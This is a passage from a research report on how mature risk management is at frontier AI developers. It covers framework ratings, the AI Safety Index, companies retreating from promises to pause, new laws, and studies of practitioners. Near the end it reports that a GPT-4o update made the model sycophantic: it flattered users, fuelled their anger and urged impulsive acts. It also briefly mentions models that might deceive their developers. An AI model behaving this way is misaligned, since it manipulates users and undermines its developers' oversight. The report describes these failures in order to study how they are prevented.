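The frameworks are especially weak on risks that nobody has thought of yet. Eight companies scored 0% and the other four scored 10% on their commitment to look for new kinds of risk before release. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still miss a risk that it doesn't list. OpenAI acknowledged in an early version of its framework that its risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive", and that version included a workstream dedicated to finding new ones. The later version that SaferAI scored has no such workstream.

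No company scored above 22% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, so yearly chances of 0.1% and 10% could both be compatible with its framework. No company sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as requiring that at most 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed.

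Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It lost marks because the policy does not make clear whether the officer should make those decisions or challenge them.

Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. The seven include Amazon and Meta, large listed companies that almost certainly employ internal auditors. Their zeros mean only that their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI safety. The study's main limitation is that it scores documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework.

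Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the frameworks, and they give three reasons. Large companies publish far more than small ones, so scoring everything they publish would favour them. A research paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing what it describes. They also say they chose practices that companies ought to document in public, so a gap in the framework is itself a fault.

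These are good reasons to read a low score as poor accountability, but not as evidence of poor practice. A high score may also be misleading. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Companies also earn credit under the criteria for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

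### When vagueness is honest

Much of the language that lost marks is vague, but some of that vagueness is reasonable because no one knows which safeguards will control a model that tries to deceive its developers. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, partly because Google DeepMind and others described research in progress where the criteria required a finished method. If they had promised a specific method, they might later have had to break the promise or use a method that didn't work.

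Stelling and colleagues reply that the value of flexibility depends on what a framework is for. They say it is useful when a framework is meant to help a company learn, but outsiders who use a framework to hold the company to account need to be able to tell whether it has kept its word, and phrases like "as appropriate" make that impossible. They also accept that outside audits can make up for looser commitments, and they give credit for such audits on some criteria.

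Scientific uncertainty does not explain all the vagueness, though. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review its plans for dealing with a dangerous model. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", although the company presumably knew which of its committees would decide. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but changed this to "may notify". The researchers found no clear public justification for either company's changes, although they accept that the companies' internal practices may not have changed.

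### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Safety frameworks are one domain, and the others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

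The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including five companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

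| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade (score) | Safety frameworks grade, 2026 | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C− | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | D− | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | D− | Not scored |
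| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | F | Not scored |

Four companies have lower grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta has a higher one. These changes are hard to interpret, partly because the institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points, so its practices may hardly have changed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after failing the domain that contains both new indicators. In that domain, reviewers criticised its chatbot for producing sexual images of real people, including children. For the first time, xAI also did not return the questionnaire.

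The reviewers' complaints about frameworks have changed little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice, and asked for measurable thresholds and independent oversight. In 2026 the reviewers again found that few thresholds had numbers and that oversight was weak. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind does not make clear who has authority to decide.

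The two ratings agree fairly well on frameworks, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used its own reviewers to grade the frameworks, but it took its indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's index places Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally. Stelling and colleagues explain that broader ratings also count things like safety research, whereas their own counted only explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's were more hedged.

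Some of the index's other domains measure more directly what companies do. For risk assessment, the reviewers considered tests that companies had already run on their main models. They found that no company had run a human uplift trial on those models, which is an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people with a harmful task. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. Readers could not have learned either fact from a framework score. Even so, the institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

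Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no frameworks of their own. The institute notes that this may partly reflect China's greater reliance on binding rules and government standards. But it also found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the severe risks that frameworks cover, which weakens that explanation.

### The views of the raters

The reviewers who grade these companies have strong opinions about AI. In statements published with the index, David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell accused them of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still manage its risks well.

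The reviewers' views on existential risk probably matter most in the existential safety domain, where no company got more than a D+. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could leave that domain out. The overall score is a simple average, and by a rough calculation, leaving the domain out would raise Anthropic from C+ to B− and OpenAI from C to C+ without changing the order of the top four. The reviewers' views on existential risk therefore affect the grades more than the ranking of the leading companies.

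The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they used. It concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgements. SaferAI has a different conflict because it wrote the benchmark, scored the companies and helped one of them write its framework. Its published reasoning is the better safeguard because readers can check each score against the company's text.

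### The retreat from promises to pause

The index's reviewers were angriest that companies had weakened their promises to stop. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

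Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining its decisions to go ahead. It can justify a decision partly by comparing its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the decision.

The reviewers found similar retreats at other developers. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and it may not increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

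One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The objection is that conditional promises can cancel each other out. Suppose four developers each promise to stop at a certain threshold unless a competitor carries on. If all four reach it in the same month, each can cite the other three as a reason to continue, and nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer to. A single developer with weak standards can also give the rest a reason to continue.

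Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a promise to pause alone makes less sense when other developers will not pause. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If a competitor already offers an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses may reduce the total danger very little, and it loses money and influence. The argument is weaker for a company in the lead, because its pause would delay the most capable model.

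Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2025 version of the policy that SaferAI scored supports this, since Anthropic said in it that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

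The same account admits that people could easily take the policy for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader, replying to the LessWrong copy of the post, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, since the companies have kept many of their other commitments, but the episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

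Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its changes with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for one. All three made their support conditional on other leading developers stopping too, under terms that everyone could verify.

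Developers revise their frameworks faster than reviewers can grade them. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the index covered version 3.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the same month the index came out. Google DeepMind and Meta have also issued new versions since SaferAI's study. Meta's new version names the executives who approve a model's release, so Meta's governance score of 15% is probably out of date.

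### What the law adds

Developers can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever they like, but the European Union's AI Act now requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and giving regulators a framework that meets its terms. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

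The Code requires several practices that SaferAI found missing. Signatories must set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, with safety margins, and assign someone, supported by internal auditors, to assure the board that the process works. This weakens the objection that SaferAI used the wrong criteria, since European regulators have adopted similar ones.

In the United States, state governments have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier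 AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published; the Commission can enforce the underlying duties | Give regulators a framework with measurable thresholds and clear responsibilities | Mainly documents, though the Commission can also evaluate models |
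| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Documents, and practice when an incident or a whistleblower exposes it |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Documents, and practice when an incident exposes it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Practice, compared with the law's requirements and the company's own framework |

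The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They set the severity but let developers decide what probability is acceptable, whereas an aviation regulator sets a risk tolerance.

The duty to follow one's own framework also favours vague wording, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise, but a violation is much harder to establish if the framework says only that the company "may" act. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses harm thresholds like those in the state laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with more extreme risks, and a court might have to decide whether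 a promise that appears only in that policy is enforceable.

The Illinois audits will be the most direct test of practice, because an outsider will check each year whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require. Anthropic already promises a roughly annual outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. An auditor with the same narrow task could confirm that a developer ran every test on schedule without checking whether the tests would detect a dangerous model. And if a company has written only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, the auditor will find it compliant even if it leaves the system running.

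## Why risk management stays immature among researchers and engineers

An auditor can establish that a developer skipped a test, but the remedy depends on the reason. Its engineers may not have known how to run the test, may have thought it irrelevant, or may have wanted to run it but had no time. Training would help mainly in the first case.

Most of the evidence on the causes comes from interviews with people who work on AI in industry. Much of it is about responsible AI, particularly fairness, so it applies only indirectly to risk management.

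### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Deng and colleagues published a review in August 2026 that brought much of this evidence together. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They kept peer-reviewed studies of practitioners in industry, and ended with 161 from 2019 to August 2025. The interview studies had 27 participants on average. About 80% of the papers included people in the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. All nine authors have written papers that qualify for the review, and five of them work at Microsoft, which makes some of the tools the studies discuss.

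In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about them. Some believed that their work raised no such issues. In later studies, people with no formal role in responsible AI could more often explain why it matters.

This probably reflects a real change, but the comparison is loose because it is mostly between different people at different companies. The best evidence is a study in which Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But they were also three years further into their careers, and the first interview may have made them more alert to the subject.

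Greater awareness did not give people the means to act on it. More than 120 of the papers reported that practitioners lacked knowledge or training, more than 120 that companies gave the work low priority, and more than 100 that the available tools and guidelines were too abstract for everyday use. These counts show how widespread the complaints are, but not which barrier does the most damage. At least 81 papers must have reported both of the first two problems, and practitioners who lack both training and time cannot easily tell which one is holding them back.

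### Missing skills and ill-fitting tools

The best evidence of missing skills comes from interview studies about fairness toolkits, software that calculates whether a model treats groups of people differently. Studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found that practitioners who wanted to use these toolkits did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity.

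Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are equal, so a test for disparate impact shows no disparity. But if 30 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified, and the tool selected only qualified people, it selected every qualified man and half of the qualified women. A test of equal opportunity compares selection rates among qualified applicants, so it would show the disparity. An engineer who does not know how the two tests differ may run only the first.

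In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. A company can therefore adopt a tool and look more mature without managing the risk any better.

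There is less evidence about training in risk methods themselves. Many AI safety experts seemed not to know what enterprise risk management was, which is consistent with a lack of training. In a 2024 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 62% of a panel of experts disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI (*AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*). One panellist, Idoia Salazar, partly blamed a shortage of people who know both AI and risk management. Others blamed the speed of the technology and the lack of accepted standards, and the panel's votes do not show how much each cause contributed.

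Even well-trained engineers can find a guideline useless. According to a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 executives, companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Many tools also examine only a model's outputs, so they give little help to the people who choose and label the data. A hospital needs different checks from a bank, yet only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a tool for a specific application, industry or stage of work.

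NIST's framework is a partial exception. Its guidance is general, but Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which practitioners were adapting such frameworks, including NIST's, to their own organisations. General guidance is apparently usable when someone has the time and skill to adapt it.

### The belief that there is nothing to manage

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied an organisation with plenty of guidance. Its governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training modules, and coached data scientists in person. In 2023 the researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions and interviewed five people.

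In the project meetings, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates after the fact to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

People who think their system is harmless have no reason to look for harm, so they seldom find anything that would change their minds. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage contributes to this. The best-known cases of AI bias involve race or gender, and someone whose product seems to involve neither may conclude that it carries no risk to privacy or physical safety either. This is conjecture, but a participant in a later part of their research, who worked on code generation, reasoned similarly, mentioning racial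 bias in predictions of reoffending as a cliché that "has nothing to do with code generation". Yet the models that frontier developers test for hacking ability include some that write code.

Open dismissal may be less common than ignorance or passive compliance. Of the 29 practitioners in that later part, the researchers classed two as resistant to responsible AI and six as calling it important but doing little about it. Seven followed the rules because their employers enforced them, nine knew little but were willing to learn, and five were already committed. These proportions do not describe the whole profession, because the researchers tried to screen out enthusiasts. They also suspect that some sceptics hid their views.

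### Passing responsibility along

Some engineers accept that a risk exists but think managing it is somebody else's job. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. One explained a lack of attention to such matters by saying "we are machine learning people, not HCI [human–computer interaction] people". Another left accessibility to the product team, and a third expected it to be added once someone commercialised the work.

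Twelve of the 16 engineers had not considered the needs of neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. This is a narrow test of responsibility, and the engineers might treat security quite differently. Their reasoning would still be dangerous if they applied it to severe risks, because a product team cannot easily remove an ability that the research team has already trained into a model.

*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who work on AI agents, describes a common line of reasoning in which AI is a neutral instrument and the ethical responsibility rests with its user. Companies further down the supply chain often place the responsibility on the developer instead. In the Accenture study, 88% held model developers responsible for the risks of generative AI. Nobody checks for a risk if the developer expects the customer to do it and the customer assumes the developer already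 has.

A company that wants to check its system may also lack the information to do so. The developer of a general model may have no access to data on how people use a customer's product, while the customer cannot see how the developer trained the model. A firm that wants to audit its system for bias may need sensitive data that only another firm holds. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" from Cobbe and colleagues for this limit on what each firm can see. Few of the 161 studies examined this limit, so nobody knows how often missing information, rather than lack of interest, prevents a check.

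### Rewards for speed and publication

When managers reward people for shipping a product, running a test that might delay it is against their interests. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI specialists often had to work within schedules and budgets that product teams had set. Participants in two recent studies said they had time only for superficial bias checks. Leaders often objected when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and some practitioners avoided the work because other projects had more resources. Start-ups had the most trouble because they were trying to survive and had no dedicated team.

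People have an obvious reason to blame their employer for work they did not do, so it helps that some of the studies report what happened when companies changed the rewards. Before 2023, documentation usually depended on volunteers. Some companies have since made it part of how they judge staff performance, and practitioners there have kept it up although it is laborious. Others worry that documentation done for this reason becomes a formality, so the change may have increased paperwork more than it improved risk management.

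Universities reward researchers mainly for publishing. A doctoral student who spends a month on a risk assessment has a month less for experiments, and reviewers judge the paper mainly on its results. These incentives plausibly discourage risk management, but there is much less evidence for this effect than for that of commercial pressure, because the review covers industry and the large surveys of AI researchers did not ask about working conditions.

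### Knowing the risk without the power to act

In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) argue that engineers' main problem is not a lack of knowledge or concern. The University of Manchester researchers interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's announcement gives the number of interviewees. The researchers used grounded theory, building their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis.

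They report that all participants, whatever their experience or employer, showed "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers knew about harms and often wanted to prevent them, but five things got in the way:

- Many worked on a technical layer far from the people whom the system affects.
- Tools and checklists took the place of ethical judgement.
- Leaders rewarded speed over rigour.
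- Commercial pressure wore down people's motivation over time.
- Companies asked engineers for ethical judgements that they had no training to make.

One participant thought all the concerns were valid, but added, "I think none of them get raised." The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that many engineers described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. Vlasceanu said raising concerns "costs you professionally".

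The researchers conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem. That goes further than their evidence, because the fifth barrier is itself a lack of training. Training may achieve nothing while the other four barriers remain, but interviews cannot test this. Engineers who agree to an in-depth interview about ethics are probably more concerned than those who decline, which may be why the pattern fitted every interviewee. By contrast, many data scientists at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed did not see any risk. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which could show how common each situation is.

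Dedicated ethics workers report a similar lack of power. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 ethics workers at technology companies and observed industry workshops and training programmes. According to a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, product teams often consulted these workers too close to a launch, and the workers could not require important fixes. They had to persuade teams one at a time, and succeeded with only some. This evidence is more useful than a general complaint about company culture because an outsider with access could check who has the authority to delay a release.

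Fear may stop people from using the influence they do have. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing company shares. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, although the headline mentions only safety. An agency's survey in the trade press is weak evidence for such a high figure, but the reasons people gave are consistent with the Manchester interviews.

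Deng and colleagues found that companies had created more professional roles, which might be expected to help. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports, however, that ethics-focused positions fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while compliance jobs multiplied. The number of ethics positions would have stayed the same only if the total had grown more than sevenfold. The effect on risk management is unclear, because a compliance officer who can cite a law may find it easier to stop a release than an ethicist who can only persuade.

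*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argues, without presenting data, that academic researchers often cannot influence whether their work ends up in military or surveillance systems. They do still decide what to publish and whether to release a model's files, and a risk assessment would be most useful to them for those decisions.

### Competition between companies

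A company that wants to reward caution may have competitors that do not. If it spends six extra weeks on testing, one of them may release first and win its customers.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines this pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight, but it has little effect on decisions. This differs from ethics washing, which concerns the image a company presents to outsiders. According to Frimpong, ethics suppression can happen when ethics teams can advise but not block, when shorter schedules leave less time for review, when responsibility is scattered across engineering, legal, policy and security departments, or when leaders put release dates first while the company continues to advertise its principles.

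The background to the comparison includes the departure of prominent ethics researchers from Google, safety-related resignations at OpenAI, concerns about controls on Meta's Llama models, and debate over how fast Microsoft was releasing generative AI. Frimpong concludes that stronger competition can weaken oversight even at companies with established responsible AI practices.

The study relies on governance documents, public statements and reports about governance disputes, which is a serious limitation for a theory about what happens inside companies. These sources seldom show what an ethics team advised or whether anyone listened. They also over-represent failures, because resignations make the news and reviews that quietly delay a product usually do not. All four companies face intense competition, so the study cannot compare them with a company under little pressure. Frimpong acknowledges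 that case studies are better for exploring processes than for proving causes, and that some organisations may keep strong oversight under pressure.

Statements by people inside the companies add some support. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) recounts the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere, but said that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon left two months before receiving any company shares, which suggests that the view was sincere but does not make it correct. Anthropic also cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. This is better evidence because it concerns a specific policy change, although companies have an interest in blaming competitors for unpopular decisions.

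### When the science is not ready

All these explanations assume that engineers could manage the risks well if they had the skill, the will and the power, which is only partly true for the most capable models. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a post that Antonin quotes that the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Changing the company's deadlines or bonuses would not by itself produce such a plan.

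*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers a way to separate this explanation from the others. It reviews the literature on each stage of the risk management process and sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds: those on which scientists lack consensus, those where frontier AI does not fit established risk management frameworks, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it.

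Their discussion of how a developer should define a system's uses seems to contain examples of all three kinds of problem. First, researchers have not settled how to predict misuse well, because a general model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Second, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. It is fairly easy to state the intended use of a tool that reads X-rays, but not of a model that can write code, give medical advice and plan a holiday. Third, developers know how to write a model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and limits, but they do so unevenly. Published lists of possible harms are available, yet most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

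More research may resolve the first kind of problem, and standards bodies can address the second by revising their texts. Only the third depends mainly on training, incentives or authority within a developer.

Gaps in the science are a weaker excuse for having no risk management process at all, because a team that cannot reliably estimate the probability of misuse can still write down its best guess, name the person responsible and set a date to review it.

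Gaps in the science and a lack of authority probably reinforce each other. An engineer who wants to delay a release needs evidence of danger, and if the tests are unreliable, a manager has good grounds to keep to the schedule. Ziosi and colleagues do not examine this interaction. To keep their project manageable, they left out monitoring, communication and record-keeping, which other schemes group under governance. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because people have studied it less. Their list therefore cannot show how much of the immaturity comes from gaps in the science.

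### What privacy law changed

Privacy is the closest thing to a historical test of whether regulation changes what developers pay attention to, because governments regulated it before they regulated AI. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, when many developers had given little thought to fairness, privacy was the main concern they raised. They often connected it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or California's privacy law. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an early study of industry developers, found that regulation forced them to consider ethical issues and made them more aware of those issues.

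Later evidence supports this. Studies of European practitioners found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI, which participants often traced to EU rules. Privacy came first in four surveys that asked practitioners to rank several concerns, but the rankings of fairness and transparency varied.

Law may not be the only reason. Deng and colleagues also cite research that credits Germany's tradition of works councils, and customers may have pushed companies towards privacy. In one of the surveys, the general public gave privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did. Nobody compared similar companies with and without the GDPR, so the size of its effect is unknown.

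Practitioners' skills lagged behind their awareness. A 2023 study found that they often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and federated learning. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Yasodara Cordova, a member of the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, recalled that organisations began to improve their privacy risk management only after nearly a decade of regulation.

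Regulation can also produce only the appearance of compliance. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care found that organisations often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues compare this with how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Those employers built procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, sometimes without changing how they treated people. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they found.

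### Trials of stories, forms and training

Nahar and colleagues tested whether stories could engage people who thought responsible AI did not concern them. Their system uses a language model to write "sticky stories" about harms a participant's own project might cause, and selects those that are concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software delays repairs to a rarely used lift, and the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

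The researchers advertised the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general, so that it would not attract only enthusiasts. The 29 participants each completed two sections of a form based on Microsoft's impact assessment, using their own projects. They completed the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either sticky stories or plain ones of similar length that a language model had written from a simple request.

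| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Participants with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as the other group. The paper's introduction has a figure of ten times more time on the task, which seems to compare the increases in time from the first section to the second. Some of the extra time went on reading, since participants could ask for more stories. One person read five and spent 31 minutes on the section. Participants with sticky stories also listed one more harm each, on average, and covered a wider range of harms.

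This is good evidence that the right material can hold people's attention for an hour, but weak evidence of lasting change. Two months later the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had seen sticky stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, while none of the other three had yet changed anything. People who had made changes had more reason to reply, and nobody checked their accounts.

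Sticky stories may also lead people to worry about the wrong things. The system chooses them for severity and surprise, not likelihood, and the researchers found that some were too dramatic to be relatable. A team that listed only the most shocking harms could neglect common, boring ones. The stories may therefore help a team identify risks, if it then estimates how likely each one is.

The first section of the form gives some idea of what a template achieves on its own. Participants listed about 1.4 harms each, and six of the 29 listed none. At the organisation the researchers observed earlier, templates came with training and personal coaching, but most data scientists still did the minimum. This suggests that training is not sufficient, though the evidence comes from one organisation and has no comparison group.

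Other studies are more favourable to checklists and guidebooks. Some practitioners said a Google guidebook alerted them to risks they had overlooked, and teams in another study had rewritten fairness checklists to suit their own work. These accounts are evidence that people use and like such tools. To find out whether the tools prevent harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without them.

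### How firmly the causes are established

Such comparisons are rare. Only two of the 161 studies in the review ran controlled experiments, and only three reported using contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work. Most of the others asked people what they do and what stops them.

People in different jobs, companies and years have described the same shortages of time, staff and skill, and it is unlikely that all of them were making excuses. This evidence establishes that the barriers exist, but not how much practice would improve if any one of them disappeared. It is strongest for weak organisational support and missing skills, and weakest for competition and academic publishing. It is unclear how far the findings apply to frontier laboratories, because most of the 161 studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI,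 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study.

A large developer could test two of the leading explanations against each other. It could randomly assign half of its teams to training in risk methods and, in a separate draw, give half of its teams the power to delay their own releases. If training improved practice only in teams that could delay a release, the Manchester researchers would be largely right that training fails because engineers lack power. If it helped just as much in the other teams, companies would have good reason to start with training, which is cheaper and much easier for managers to accept.

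## What low maturity leads to

Training engineers, or letting them delay a release, is worthwhile only if weak risk management leads to worse results. The best evidence that it does comes from developers that have explained their own failures in enough detail for outsiders to see which check was missing.

A catastrophe, the worst consequence of low maturity, is still a prediction, though accidents in other industries make it plausible. In 1986, managers at a NASA contractor overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could weaken the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, and all seven crew members died. However, the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be estimated from such comparisons.

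### Failures that developers have explained

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so using these ratings probably weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

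OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no test for it that a model had to pass before release. Some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

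OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has not published a count of the people harmed. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.

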